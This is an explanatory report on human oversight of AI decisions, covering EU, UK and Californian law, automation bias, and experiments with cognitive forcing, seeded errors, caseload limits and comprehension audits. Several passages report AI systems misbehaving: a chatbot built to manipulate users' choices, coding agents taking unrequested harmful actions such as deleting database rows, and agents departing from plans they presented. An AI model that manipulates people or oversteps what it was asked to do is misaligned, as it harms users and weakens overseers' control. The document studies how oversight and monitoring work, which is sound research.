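### The score as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, there would have been a gap in people's protection, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had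 calculated the score and Article 22 would not have covered SCHUFA.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) interpret the judgment as setting a test of whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. Under this test, an office can't defend its decisions just by proving that the caseworker could have refused. This matters because authority is the requirement that lasts longest as oversight erodes.

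The test might also apply at the assistance stage. In Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts, the agent's preference determined about 72% of the choices, although the analysts made every choice themselves. If a caseworker relied as heavily on the suggestion "probably a couple", a claimant could argue that the suggestion was the decision. But nobody knows whether a court would agree. SCHUFA's score was a calculated probability about a person's future payments, and the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judgment sets no percentage threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score.

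Counting how often people agree with the AI would not show whether their involvement is real either, because a caseworker who works out every answer on her own will still agree with an accurate AI most of the time.

### What the AI Act asks of designers and employers

While Article 22 applies to decisions, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to the design of high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (the companies that develop these systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

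The provider must also enable her "to remain aware" that she may rely on the output too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify her, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual.

Most of Article 14 concerns what a person is able to do, so it does little to distinguish the three stages. The caseworker's screen is the same at the review and approval stages, so a design that complies when she has ten minutes presumably still complies when she has two. Only one paragraph requires people to check something. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as live face recognition, before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt where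 this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The employer is responsible for the two minutes. Article 26(2) requires employers and other organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, though a claimant's lawyer could argue that "support" includes enough time to do the reading, which takes eight minutes. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise how the Act divides these duties. Only the provider has an explicit duty concerning automation bias, although the employer controls several of its causes, including the workload.

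Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems like the benefits office's and, according to the law firm VdA, from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement bodies. It also softens an existing duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

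The office could meet both duties and still fall under Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a decision can count as automated even when the system is well designed and the reviewer knows about automation bias, because the SCHUFA test depends on how much the output determined the result.

### The British test

Since 5 February 2026, Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has treated a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system of safeguards. Outside sensitive areas such as health data, an organisation may usually leave a decision to software, provided it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

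The regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists what makes human involvement meaningful. The person should assess the decision while she can still influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, be trained to understand the system and its limits, and consider the data behind the decision. She has to review every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of how the person was involved.

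A caseworker in our office who needs eight minutes to read a file can read at most 52 in a seven-hour day. She approves 210, so she can't have considered the full file for at least 158 of them. If the office were in Britain, it would struggle to show that those decisions meet the guidance.

The regulator found the same problem among employers that use AI to score job applicants. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most of them believed that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose whom to advance. In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator assesses each decision separately, even when the same manager makes them all, and it treats the red rejections as solely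 automated.

An employer in this position can either give every candidate a proper review or accept that the software decides and apply the safeguards. An employer who takes the second option is at least honest about who decides, but much of the protection depends on people contesting decisions, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process includes no opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence them. A caseworker who clicks "approve" 210 times a day has that opportunity each time, so all three stages would pass this test.

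The broader British test isn't final. The guidance was still a draft when the Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November under the new regulator's name, lists its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Ministers can also decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether certain kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement.

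### A Californian rule

California's privacy regulations use a similar test for businesses that make significant decisions about people, such as those on jobs or loans. A business has to comply with the rules if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the decision-maker knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. Rijo reports that businesses must comply from 1 January 2027.

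The requirement to analyse other relevant information would help someone like the cleaner, because a reviewer who reads only the draft's "income above threshold" has not looked at the payslip. But the regulations cover businesses, so they would not apply to a public benefits office. They also don't set a minimum time for the review, and a business could dispute which documents were relevant.

### Evidence of involvement, but no catch rate

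The most detailed account of what oversight needs is *TechDispatch #2/2025*, published in September 2025 by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The document has no legal force, and the EDPS stated that it was not offering a legal interpretation. It recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is operating autonomously. It also recommends that reviewers have enough time, no reason to fear the consequences of an override, and training that includes examples of the system's failures.

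The EDPS also wants outside auditors to examine how far reviewers depend on the system. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing domestic violence risk. The audit found that police officers followed the tool's recommendation in 95% of cases, which the EDPS treats as a reason to ask whether the officers were judging independently.

| Source of the test | Authority | Competence | Time | Records or checks of the review | Measured catch rate |
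|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 and EU guidance | Yes | Yes | Not named | How far a person is involved | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Not named | No specific count of overrides | No |
| British draft guidance | Yes | Yes | Not named | How the person was involved | No |
| California's definition | Yes | Yes | Not named | None specified | No |
| EDPS paper (not binding) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Audits of reliance on the system | No |

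None of these tests measures what share of the AI's errors the reviewer catches. They can expose the approval stage, at least when somebody compares the number of decisions with the hours worked, but they are much less able to expose a review that is sincere and ineffective. A caseworker who spends ten minutes on the cleaner's file, checks every figure and misses the word "arrears" has followed the British guidance in full.

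One reason is that a catch rate requires agreement on what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% minimum set by a common rule of thumb. A reviewer could still conclude that the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. If she approves the list, people may disagree about whether she missed an error. This objection is weaker for the cleaner's income, because the benefit rules determine the correct figure.

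The AI Act does require a system's technical documentation to include its expected accuracy. An inspector could compare the expected error rate with the office's override rate to put an upper limit on the catch rate, as in the earlier arithmetic. The provider's figure may not hold for this office's claimants, but a low limit would give the inspector a reason to test the reviewers directly, which the next section describes.

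### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He also found that requiring it anyway gives governments a reason to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the people who operate the algorithms.

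Green's second point can hold even when everyone follows the rules. If no person reviewed an algorithm's decisions, the agency using it might have to show that it was accurate and fair. If a caseworker has the final say, the agency can answer that she will correct its mistakes. Poland's labour ministry likewise stressed that clerks had the final say over its profiles. The EDPS recommends better oversight, but it also worries that organisations will use people as a safety net for systems they should not have deployed, and will test those systems less thoroughly.

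An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives this some support. The EDPS reports that 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending worked without AI recommendations, with recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, or with recommendations from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A law could not have relied on these reviewers to remove discrimination.

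Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision and to produce evidence that people can oversee the algorithm as planned. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

The main reply is that oversight rules also create enforceable duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a provider must check whether its measures against automation bias work, not just mention the bias. Evidence that reviewers followed the machine uncritically could help prove a breach. Under Article 22, a decision with only a token reviewer still falls under the rules for automated decisions, so adding one brings no legal benefit.

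Regulators enforce Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros after 171 French drivers complained about automatic suspensions and deactivations, and about how little Uber had told them. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls it the second-largest penalty under European privacy law. The fine covered practices from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has appealed. According to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, no human had reviewed the deactivations, so the regulator did not have to decide how much review is enough.

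Ineffective review would be harder to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision can rarely establish automation bias, and that re-enacting the review as an experiment would probably cost too much for a court case. They expect courts to rely on experts, who could look for signs of inattention in the timing of reviewers' decisions. This method would work against an office whose caseworkers approve 210 drafts a day, but it would have revealed little about the workers who checked emissions tables, because they spent almost exactly as long on the wrong values as on the right ones.

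The reply to Green is therefore much stronger for empty approvals than for reviews that catch few errors. His proposal would help with those reviews, and it doesn't require abolishing the existing duties. Johann Laux, one of the two scholars who defend the effectiveness standard, has himself proposed that organisations test how well their human oversight works and publish the results. A regulator with those results would not have to infer from a time log whether the reviewers could have caught the error in the cleaner's claim.

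## Which changes make reviewers catch more errors

A manager who wants the caseworker to catch more of the AI's errors can change when she sees its answer, what she has to do before approving it, how many drafts she gets and what happens afterwards. Researchers have tested some of these changes, but others are only proposals. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty but report no trials of their own.

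Since reviewers can catch more errors just by objecting more often, a fair test of a remedy also counts the correct answers they spoil.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that a person has to think before accepting an answer. Doctors used it before AI, in methods such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked which ingredient contained the most carbohydrate and what should replace it. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

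In some versions of the task, workers saw the advice and an explanation immediately. In the cognitive forcing versions, they had to either answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw them. One version had no AI.

| Version of the task | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it across all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
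| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. The total score stayed about the same. The averages imply that when the AI was right, workers found the ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. This loss of about five points nearly cancelled out the 19-point gain on questions where the AI was wrong, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

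If the AI were more accurate, wrong only 4% of the time, and both effects stayed the same size, forcing would gain less than one correct answer in 100 and lose almost five. Forcing could still be worthwhile where a missed error does far more harm than a mistaken override.

The three kinds of forcing did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first to a 30-second delay. People rated the most effective designs lowest. Only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited on a stricter score that also required choosing the best replacement.

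Later trials tested whether it helps professionals to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded their own diagnosis first agreed less with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their first answer, and they took no longer overall. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who ignored it missed some good advice. But those who saw its answers at the start did only slightly better, because they also followed its mistakes.

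In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 American physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. They scored 85% when they could use the AI from the start and 82% when they had to answer first, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 75% with ordinary reference tools. The physicians who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

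This AI scored 87% on its own, so the trial mostly measured how well physicians used good advice, rather than whether they would catch bad advice. In the heart-sound trial, where the AI did fail, judging before seeing its advice did not protect against its errors.

Everett and colleagues also saw signs in the transcripts that the physicians' answers had influenced the AI's second opinion. The physicians had pasted their answers into the system, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently first. An office that wants two independent views has to hide the caseworker's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the caseworker.

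*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of this research, rates cognitive forcing as a positive influence, but its summary table cites only one study for that rating. The trials with professionals had less encouraging results. Judging first seems to make people stick to their own view, which helps when that view is better than the AI's. The caseworker may well know more than the AI about arrears, so the office could hide the draft at first for claims with irregular income and show it immediately for the rest.

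### Questions and warnings

Some designers try to make reviewers think by asking them a question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans for five writing tasks and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final opinion, one group had to identify an assumption behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if its most important step failed, and a third had to do both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

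None of the questions significantly reduced people's acceptance of flawed plans compared with the control group. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the question about assumptions, but it significantly outperformed only the question about a failed step. In the raw figures, people who answered the assumptions question also gave the most accurate feedback, but after adjustment for differences between people and tasks, their odds of being accurate were lower than the control group's. Because the two analyses conflict, there is little reason to add either question to a review screen. Participants found the question about a failed step more helpful, although it did not help them catch errors.

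A simple warning helped people resist a manipulative chatbot in *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment in which 150 people used the chatbot to plan a trip and a work presentation. Without warnings, people went along with 71.7% of the chatbot's attempts to manipulate their choices. When a second system warned them at the moment of an attempt, the figure was 53.7%. A third group also had to write a reply to the warning, and they did not resist detectably better than people with no warning. The researchers suggest that writing the reply may have used up attention that people needed for the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention.

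Each group had only 30 people, and their choices had no real consequences. This kind of warning also requires a second system that can detect when something is wrong. The system in the experiment agreed with the script about 80% of the time.

A general warning about the AI's error rate needs no such system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias. The wording of the warning may matter. In one of the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, all set in a medical context, Vicente and Matute presented the AI's error rate either as its accuracy or as its risk of error. Emphasising the risk better protected people from the AI's bias. The benefits office could tell caseworkers that one draft in 25 is wrong instead of calling the AI 96% accurate. Such a notice is easy to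 add, but caseworkers would probably stop noticing it if it appeared on every draft.

### Seeded errors

Airport security has used seeded errors since the 1990s, in a method called threat image projection. While a screener examines luggage, software occasionally inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real bag. If she raises the alarm, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial, and she checks the real bag again without it. If she lets the bag through, the software shows her what she missed. It records the result in both cases.

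Seeded threats counter the low-prevalence effect by making targets more common, and they give the screener immediate feedback on what she missed.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested this combination in laboratory search tasks in 2007. Short practice periods with many targets and full feedback kept misses down when people went back to searching for rare targets without feedback. Several other attempts to reduce misses failed. The practice mainly made people more willing to report a target and didn't improve their ability to see one, so they also raised more false alarms. In an airport, a false alarm takes a few minutes of searching a bag. At the benefits office, more mistaken overrides could cancel out the gain from catching more errors if the AI is accurate.

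The office could plant faulty drafts in much the same way. Somebody takes an old claim that the office decided correctly, writes a draft refusal that counts arrears as ordinary income, and puts the draft in the queue. Once the caseworker responds, the software tells her about the error and deletes the draft, so no claimant receives it.

Suppose a reviewer catches 7 of 50 seeded errors. Her measured catch rate is 14%, but in a sample this small, she might have caught five or ten with slightly different luck. The true catch rates reasonably compatible with her result, given by the 95% confidence interval, run from about 7% to 26%. Her manager can be fairly confident that she misses most errors of this kind, but can't be sure of her exact catch rate.

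If she catches 12 of 50 the next month, her measured rate rises to 24%, with a range of about 14% to 37%. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five, so the increase is weak evidence that a new training course helped. Narrowing the range takes many more seeded errors. Catching 28 of 200 is also a rate of 14%, but its range is about 10% to 19%.

The result also depends on which errors the office plants. The workers who checked emissions tables caught most wrong digits but missed most of the errors that they could spot only by knowing the rules. An office that planted only typing mistakes could report a high catch rate while its caseworkers missed most cases like the cleaner's. The office should base its planted errors on mistakes the AI has made, and report the catch rate separately for each kind.

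Seeding also takes time. Reading 50 extra files at eight minutes each takes nearly seven hours. Caseworkers may also learn to recognise the planted drafts, especially if the office reuses them, and the test would then no longer measure how well they catch errors in their ordinary work.

Researchers have successfully used planted errors to measure how well people catch mistakes, including in Anthropic's test of permission prompts and in the breast-screening study, but there is less evidence that planting errors improves everyday review of AI judgments. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a reviewer who misses a planted error should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a hidden security hole in a program, across all the work of a company's AI agents. The company would report the share of flaws that both its AI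 monitors and its human reviewers missed, and how long it took to flag, review and fix a problem. The share missed by both matters because human reviewers can't catch a flaw that the monitors never send them.

### Fewer and larger questions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. People may check plans more carefully, which would suggest that an agent should ask fewer and larger questions, but the comparison doesn't prove this.

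People have more to object to in a plan than in a single step. Suppose a user would reject 3% of single steps, and a plan contains 16 steps. If she judges each step exactly as before and her objections are unrelated, the chance that she objects to at least one is 1 − 0.97^16, or about 39%. She would reject plans about 13 times as often as single steps without checking any more carefully.

People also reject plans that contain no error. A user may prefer another approach, or realise from reading the plan that she asked for the wrong thing. Most single permission prompts concern safe, routine commands, so "yes" is usually the right answer. Users who ask for a plan may also be more careful or have harder work. A fair test would plant the same dangerous step in a plan for half the users and in a single prompt for the other half, then compare how many in each group catch it.

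It still makes sense to ask fewer questions, because each one interrupts the user and repeated, similar requests encourage habituation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions at once. If the reviewer instead approves a plan beforehand, the agent may then do something other than what it said it would.

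Two AI systems with nearly the same accuracy can require different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To make the combined work of system and reviewers 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. An organisation choosing between two systems could therefore save more reviewing time by testing them with its reviewers than by comparing their accuracy.

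Requiring someone's approval before work continues doesn't ensure that they check anything. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026, *Usable Is Not Enough*) built a system that helps researchers review scientific literature and requires them to approve the search strategy, the selected papers and the final report. After about 15 minutes with it, 63 users rated how much they trusted its summaries without further human checking, and 35% gave a four or five out of five. The survey measured attitudes after a short trial, so it doesn't establish how many would skip the checks in a real review. But people who already trust the summaries have little reason to check them before approving.

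### Rotation, caseload limits and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, moving reviewers between tasks, and sharing long or high-stakes oversight among several people. These measures address fatigue and fading attention without relying on reviewers to notice that they are tired. Airport screeners in the European Union already work this way, normally looking at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time and then doing other work for at least ten. A caseworker could alternate between drafts and phone calls, although she would need some time to get back into the files after each switch.

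Rotation can also mean switching the AI off for a while. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this with a simulated flight like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. At first, people missed most of the automation's failures. The researchers then had some of them monitor the engines by hand for ten minutes. When the automation took over again, these people caught significantly more of its failures than those who had used it throughout. Ten minutes is too short to restore a lost skill, so the exercise probably worked by drawing their attention back to the engines. The experiment is the most direct support for regular work without AI, but it took place in a simulator and lasted only hours.

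Regular practice is also meant to prevent deskilling, which takes much longer to develop. There is little evidence that AI causes deskilling among experienced professionals, so the benefit of preventing it is uncertain. Practice is easier to justify for new caseworkers, who would otherwise never decide a claim from scratch.

Deciding one claim a day without AI would take a caseworker about 42 minutes, a tenth of her working day. This would give her practice and could also help the office estimate how often the AI is wrong. If the AI drafts a decision on the same claim and the office hides it until she has finished, any disagreement means that one of them is wrong. Five caseworkers would produce 200 such comparisons in 40 working days, enough for a rough estimate if somebody competent settles the disagreements.

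A caseload limit gives reviewers time, which training can't replace. The United States limits the technicians who examine cervical smears to 100 slides a day. For the caseworker, the limit would be the 52 files she can read a day. She now approves 210 drafts a day, so the office would need about four caseworkers for every one it has, or it could no longer say that someone reviews every decision.

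A caseload limit may help, since patent examiners searched less and granted weaker patents when they had fewer hours. But a limit would make careful review possible without ensuring it. The workers who checked emissions tables had enough time and still missed most of the rule errors. And if the office cuts the caseload but keeps a target that rewards speed, caseworkers may just finish early.

### Second readers and comprehension audits

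A second reader can re-examine a random sample of the decisions the caseworker approved. American laboratories do this with cervical smears, rechecking at least a tenth of the cases a technician has called negative. The second reader should start from the file, without seeing the draft or the caseworker's approval, or she may repeat the same mistake.

Random second review corrects few errors directly. If a second reader checks 10% of approvals and catches 70% of the errors in them, she stops 7% of the errors that would otherwise have escaped. Rechecking 21 of the caseworker's 210 daily approvals would take the second reader nearly three hours. Random review is mainly useful because it finds errors nobody planted, which lets the manager estimate what the first review misses. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* also rates second opinions as helpful, but its rating is based on studies of advice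 on a decision rather than rechecks of randomly sampled approvals.

People may also check more carefully if they know somebody could ask them about a decision. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues build on this by proposing comprehension audits, in which staff have to show that they understand the AI-written work they approved.

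The audits are designed for companies that use AI to do AI research. An independent auditor studies a piece of work, such as a new training method, and calls in the people responsible for it at short notice. In a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, they explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display material but not to answer the questions. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them must understand it adequately and have understood it when they approved the work. If they fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they have fixed the gap in their understanding.

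A fairly small number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If the staff would fail on a quarter of all pieces of work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). If they would fail on only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that no company has tried comprehension audits yet. Staff might study the work just before the meeting, nervous people might do worse than they should, and an auditor who depends on the company for income might be lenient. To make cheating less tempting, the proposal forbids punishing individuals for a failed audit, so the consequences fall on the project. But that rule could also weaken the sense of personal accountability that made people check more in Mosier's experiment.

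A reviewer can understand the work and still miss errors, as when a programmer explains a design very well but overlooks a mistake in one line. For the caseworker, the audit could be much shorter. Somebody picks a claim she approved that morning, closes the file and asks which months' income the decision relied on and whether any of them were unusual. She should be able to answer if she read the payslips, but if she only read the draft, she will probably repeat "income above threshold".

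### Signs of the stage an organisation has reached

A manager can use the same measures to tell whether her staff are still reviewing the AI's judgments or have started approving them without review. She needs several measures, because any single one can mislead.

| Sign | Assistance | Review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Close to the time it takes to decide a case | At least the time it takes to read the file, and longer for difficult cases | Far below reading time, and similar for easy and difficult cases |
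| Overrides | None to count, because there is no draft | Roughly in line with the AI's error rate, and mostly right when someone rechecks them | Well below the AI's error rate |
| Seeded errors | She notices wrong information or advice planted in a summary | She catches many, including those that only the file reveals | She catches few, mostly those visible in the draft |
| Explaining a decision | She can explain how she reached it from the evidence | She can say what she checked and what would have changed her mind | She can only repeat the AI's reason |

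Review time is the easiest measure to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that don't get longer as the work becomes more complex. A review far shorter than the time needed to read the file is strong evidence of rubber-stamping, but a longer one proves little because the caseworker may have left the file open while she answered the phone. How often she opens the original documents is also worth recording, especially in high-stakes cases.

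Overrides are informative only if the office knows roughly how often the AI is wrong, and they can fall for several reasons. Bodkin and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they studied code review in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% on code with traceable AI use, but also by 54% on other code, some of which may have involved AI that left no trace. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code, so reviewers may simply have had too much to read.

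Seeded errors give the most direct evidence of whether reviewers catch mistakes, though a small sample limits what they can show. Asking reviewers to explain their decisions is less reliable at the assistance stage, because a person can give a good reason without knowing that she took it from the AI, as many of the analysts in Anthropic's trial did. Asking about a detail that is in the file but not in the AI's summary makes it harder for reviewers to pass by repeating what the AI wrote.

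Organisations can also use errors discovered later to check whether their reviews work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording, for each defect in AI-generated work, whether a person reviewed the work, what kind of review it was, how much AI helped with the review, and when somebody found the defect. If most of the defects had passed a human review, the reviews are probably not working. But this evidence comes late and leaves out defects that nobody finds.

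Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start working to meet the targets. If the manager sets a minimum of eight minutes per draft, caseworkers can leave each one open for eight minutes without reading it. If she rewards overrides, they can change drafts that were already right. She will get more accurate figures if she uses them to adjust caseloads and training, not to rate individual caseworkers.

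At the benefits office, the caseworker spends two minutes on files that take eight minutes to read. Suppose she also overrides 0.6% of the drafts although an audit found that 4% are wrong, catches only 7 of 50 errors planted to test her, and can't say which months the cleaner's income came from. Then the office has reached the approval stage, even if it still officially calls her work a review.

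## Whether to replace the human approver with an automatic check

Managers who find that their caseworkers approve drafts without reading them have two honest options. They can restore real review, which in our office would take about four times as many caseworkers, or they can stop asking caseworkers to sign off and have software check each draft instead. This check can be a second AI model that judges the first one's drafts, or a set of fixed rules that the drafts must satisfy.

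Some software projects already do without a human approver. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) covers 230 pull requests from AI agents that public projects accepted in May and early June 2026. No human reviewer other than the author had looked at 44.3% of them. The sample is small, and some of the people who ran the agents may have read the code themselves.

### The case for removal

An approver who catches 15% of the AI's errors adds time to every case, and her signature makes it look as though the office has a safeguard, so managers may skip audits they would otherwise think necessary. She may also change enough correct answers to wrong ones to cancel out the errors she catches. If so, removing her would make decisions faster and no less accurate, and her signature could no longer lead managers to skip audits.

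The case for an automatic check is stronger for agents that work through long tasks. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argued in December 2026 that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, according to Mzekandaba's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (2026). (0.999^1000 is about 37%.) If a person who approves every step stops 13.6% of the errors, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands did, the chance of an error-free run rises only to 42%. With an automatic check that stops 89%, like the classifier in that experiment, it rises to 90%. Real errors are seldom independent and many do no harm, but the calculation shows why a weak check on each step achieves so little.

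Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register in a 2026 interview that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He compared the work to answering alarms in an emergency room. A nurse jumps at every beep on her first day, but after weeks of false alarms she stops responding and eventually misses a real one. Brandwine calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal.

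He gave no measurements, though Anthropic's testers did catch fewer dangerous commands late in a session. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* describes Amazon's alternative, which combines fixed bans on destructive actions, a limit on each agent's permissions, and narrower permissions for each task. Hembree points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that customers can run far more of them if nobody has to approve each action.

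### Flagged sessions at Anthropic

Evidence from real work is scarce. In the announcement that reported its tester experiment, Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, only from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model then graded each session on two scales: harm, from 0 (a fully reversible action) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company), and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

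Anthropic counted harm as serious if it was grade 7 or above, with grade 7 covering actions such as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common harm was across all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, ten of each kind did serious harm, and the monitoring flagged all of those. If it flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though harm was equally common. The monitoring might flag more harmless automatic sessions because the agent works for longer without stopping. The selection could also have led the shares to understate a real advantage of automatic sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how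 many sessions it flagged.

No one assigned users to manual approval or the automatic check, so those who kept manual approval may have had riskier projects. Some of them may not have seen the harmful command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

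Using a model as the grader may also have favoured the automatic check. Any harm in an automatic session came from actions the classifier had let through. If the grading model classifies actions much as the classifier does, it will miss some of that harm but still detect harm that a human let through. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Together with the tester experiment, the comparison makes it likely that the automatic check stops more than a typical user does, but I would not rely on the ratio of 6.3 to 2.4.

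### When people make the AI's answers worse

An approver who only misses errors leaves the AI's accuracy unchanged, but research on people working with AI suggests that an approver can also lower it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone but fell 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) short of whichever was better alone.

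The average combines gains and losses. The pair outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks for which the same research team used equally accurate AI. The table adds a medical example from *RareLens* (2026), a study of a system for diagnosing and managing rare diseases.

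| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Handling a rare-disease case correctly from start to finish | 0.8% | 21.3% | 10.0% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to follow the AI. For example, someone who can barely distinguish fake reviews from real ones has little basis for overruling software that can tell them apart.

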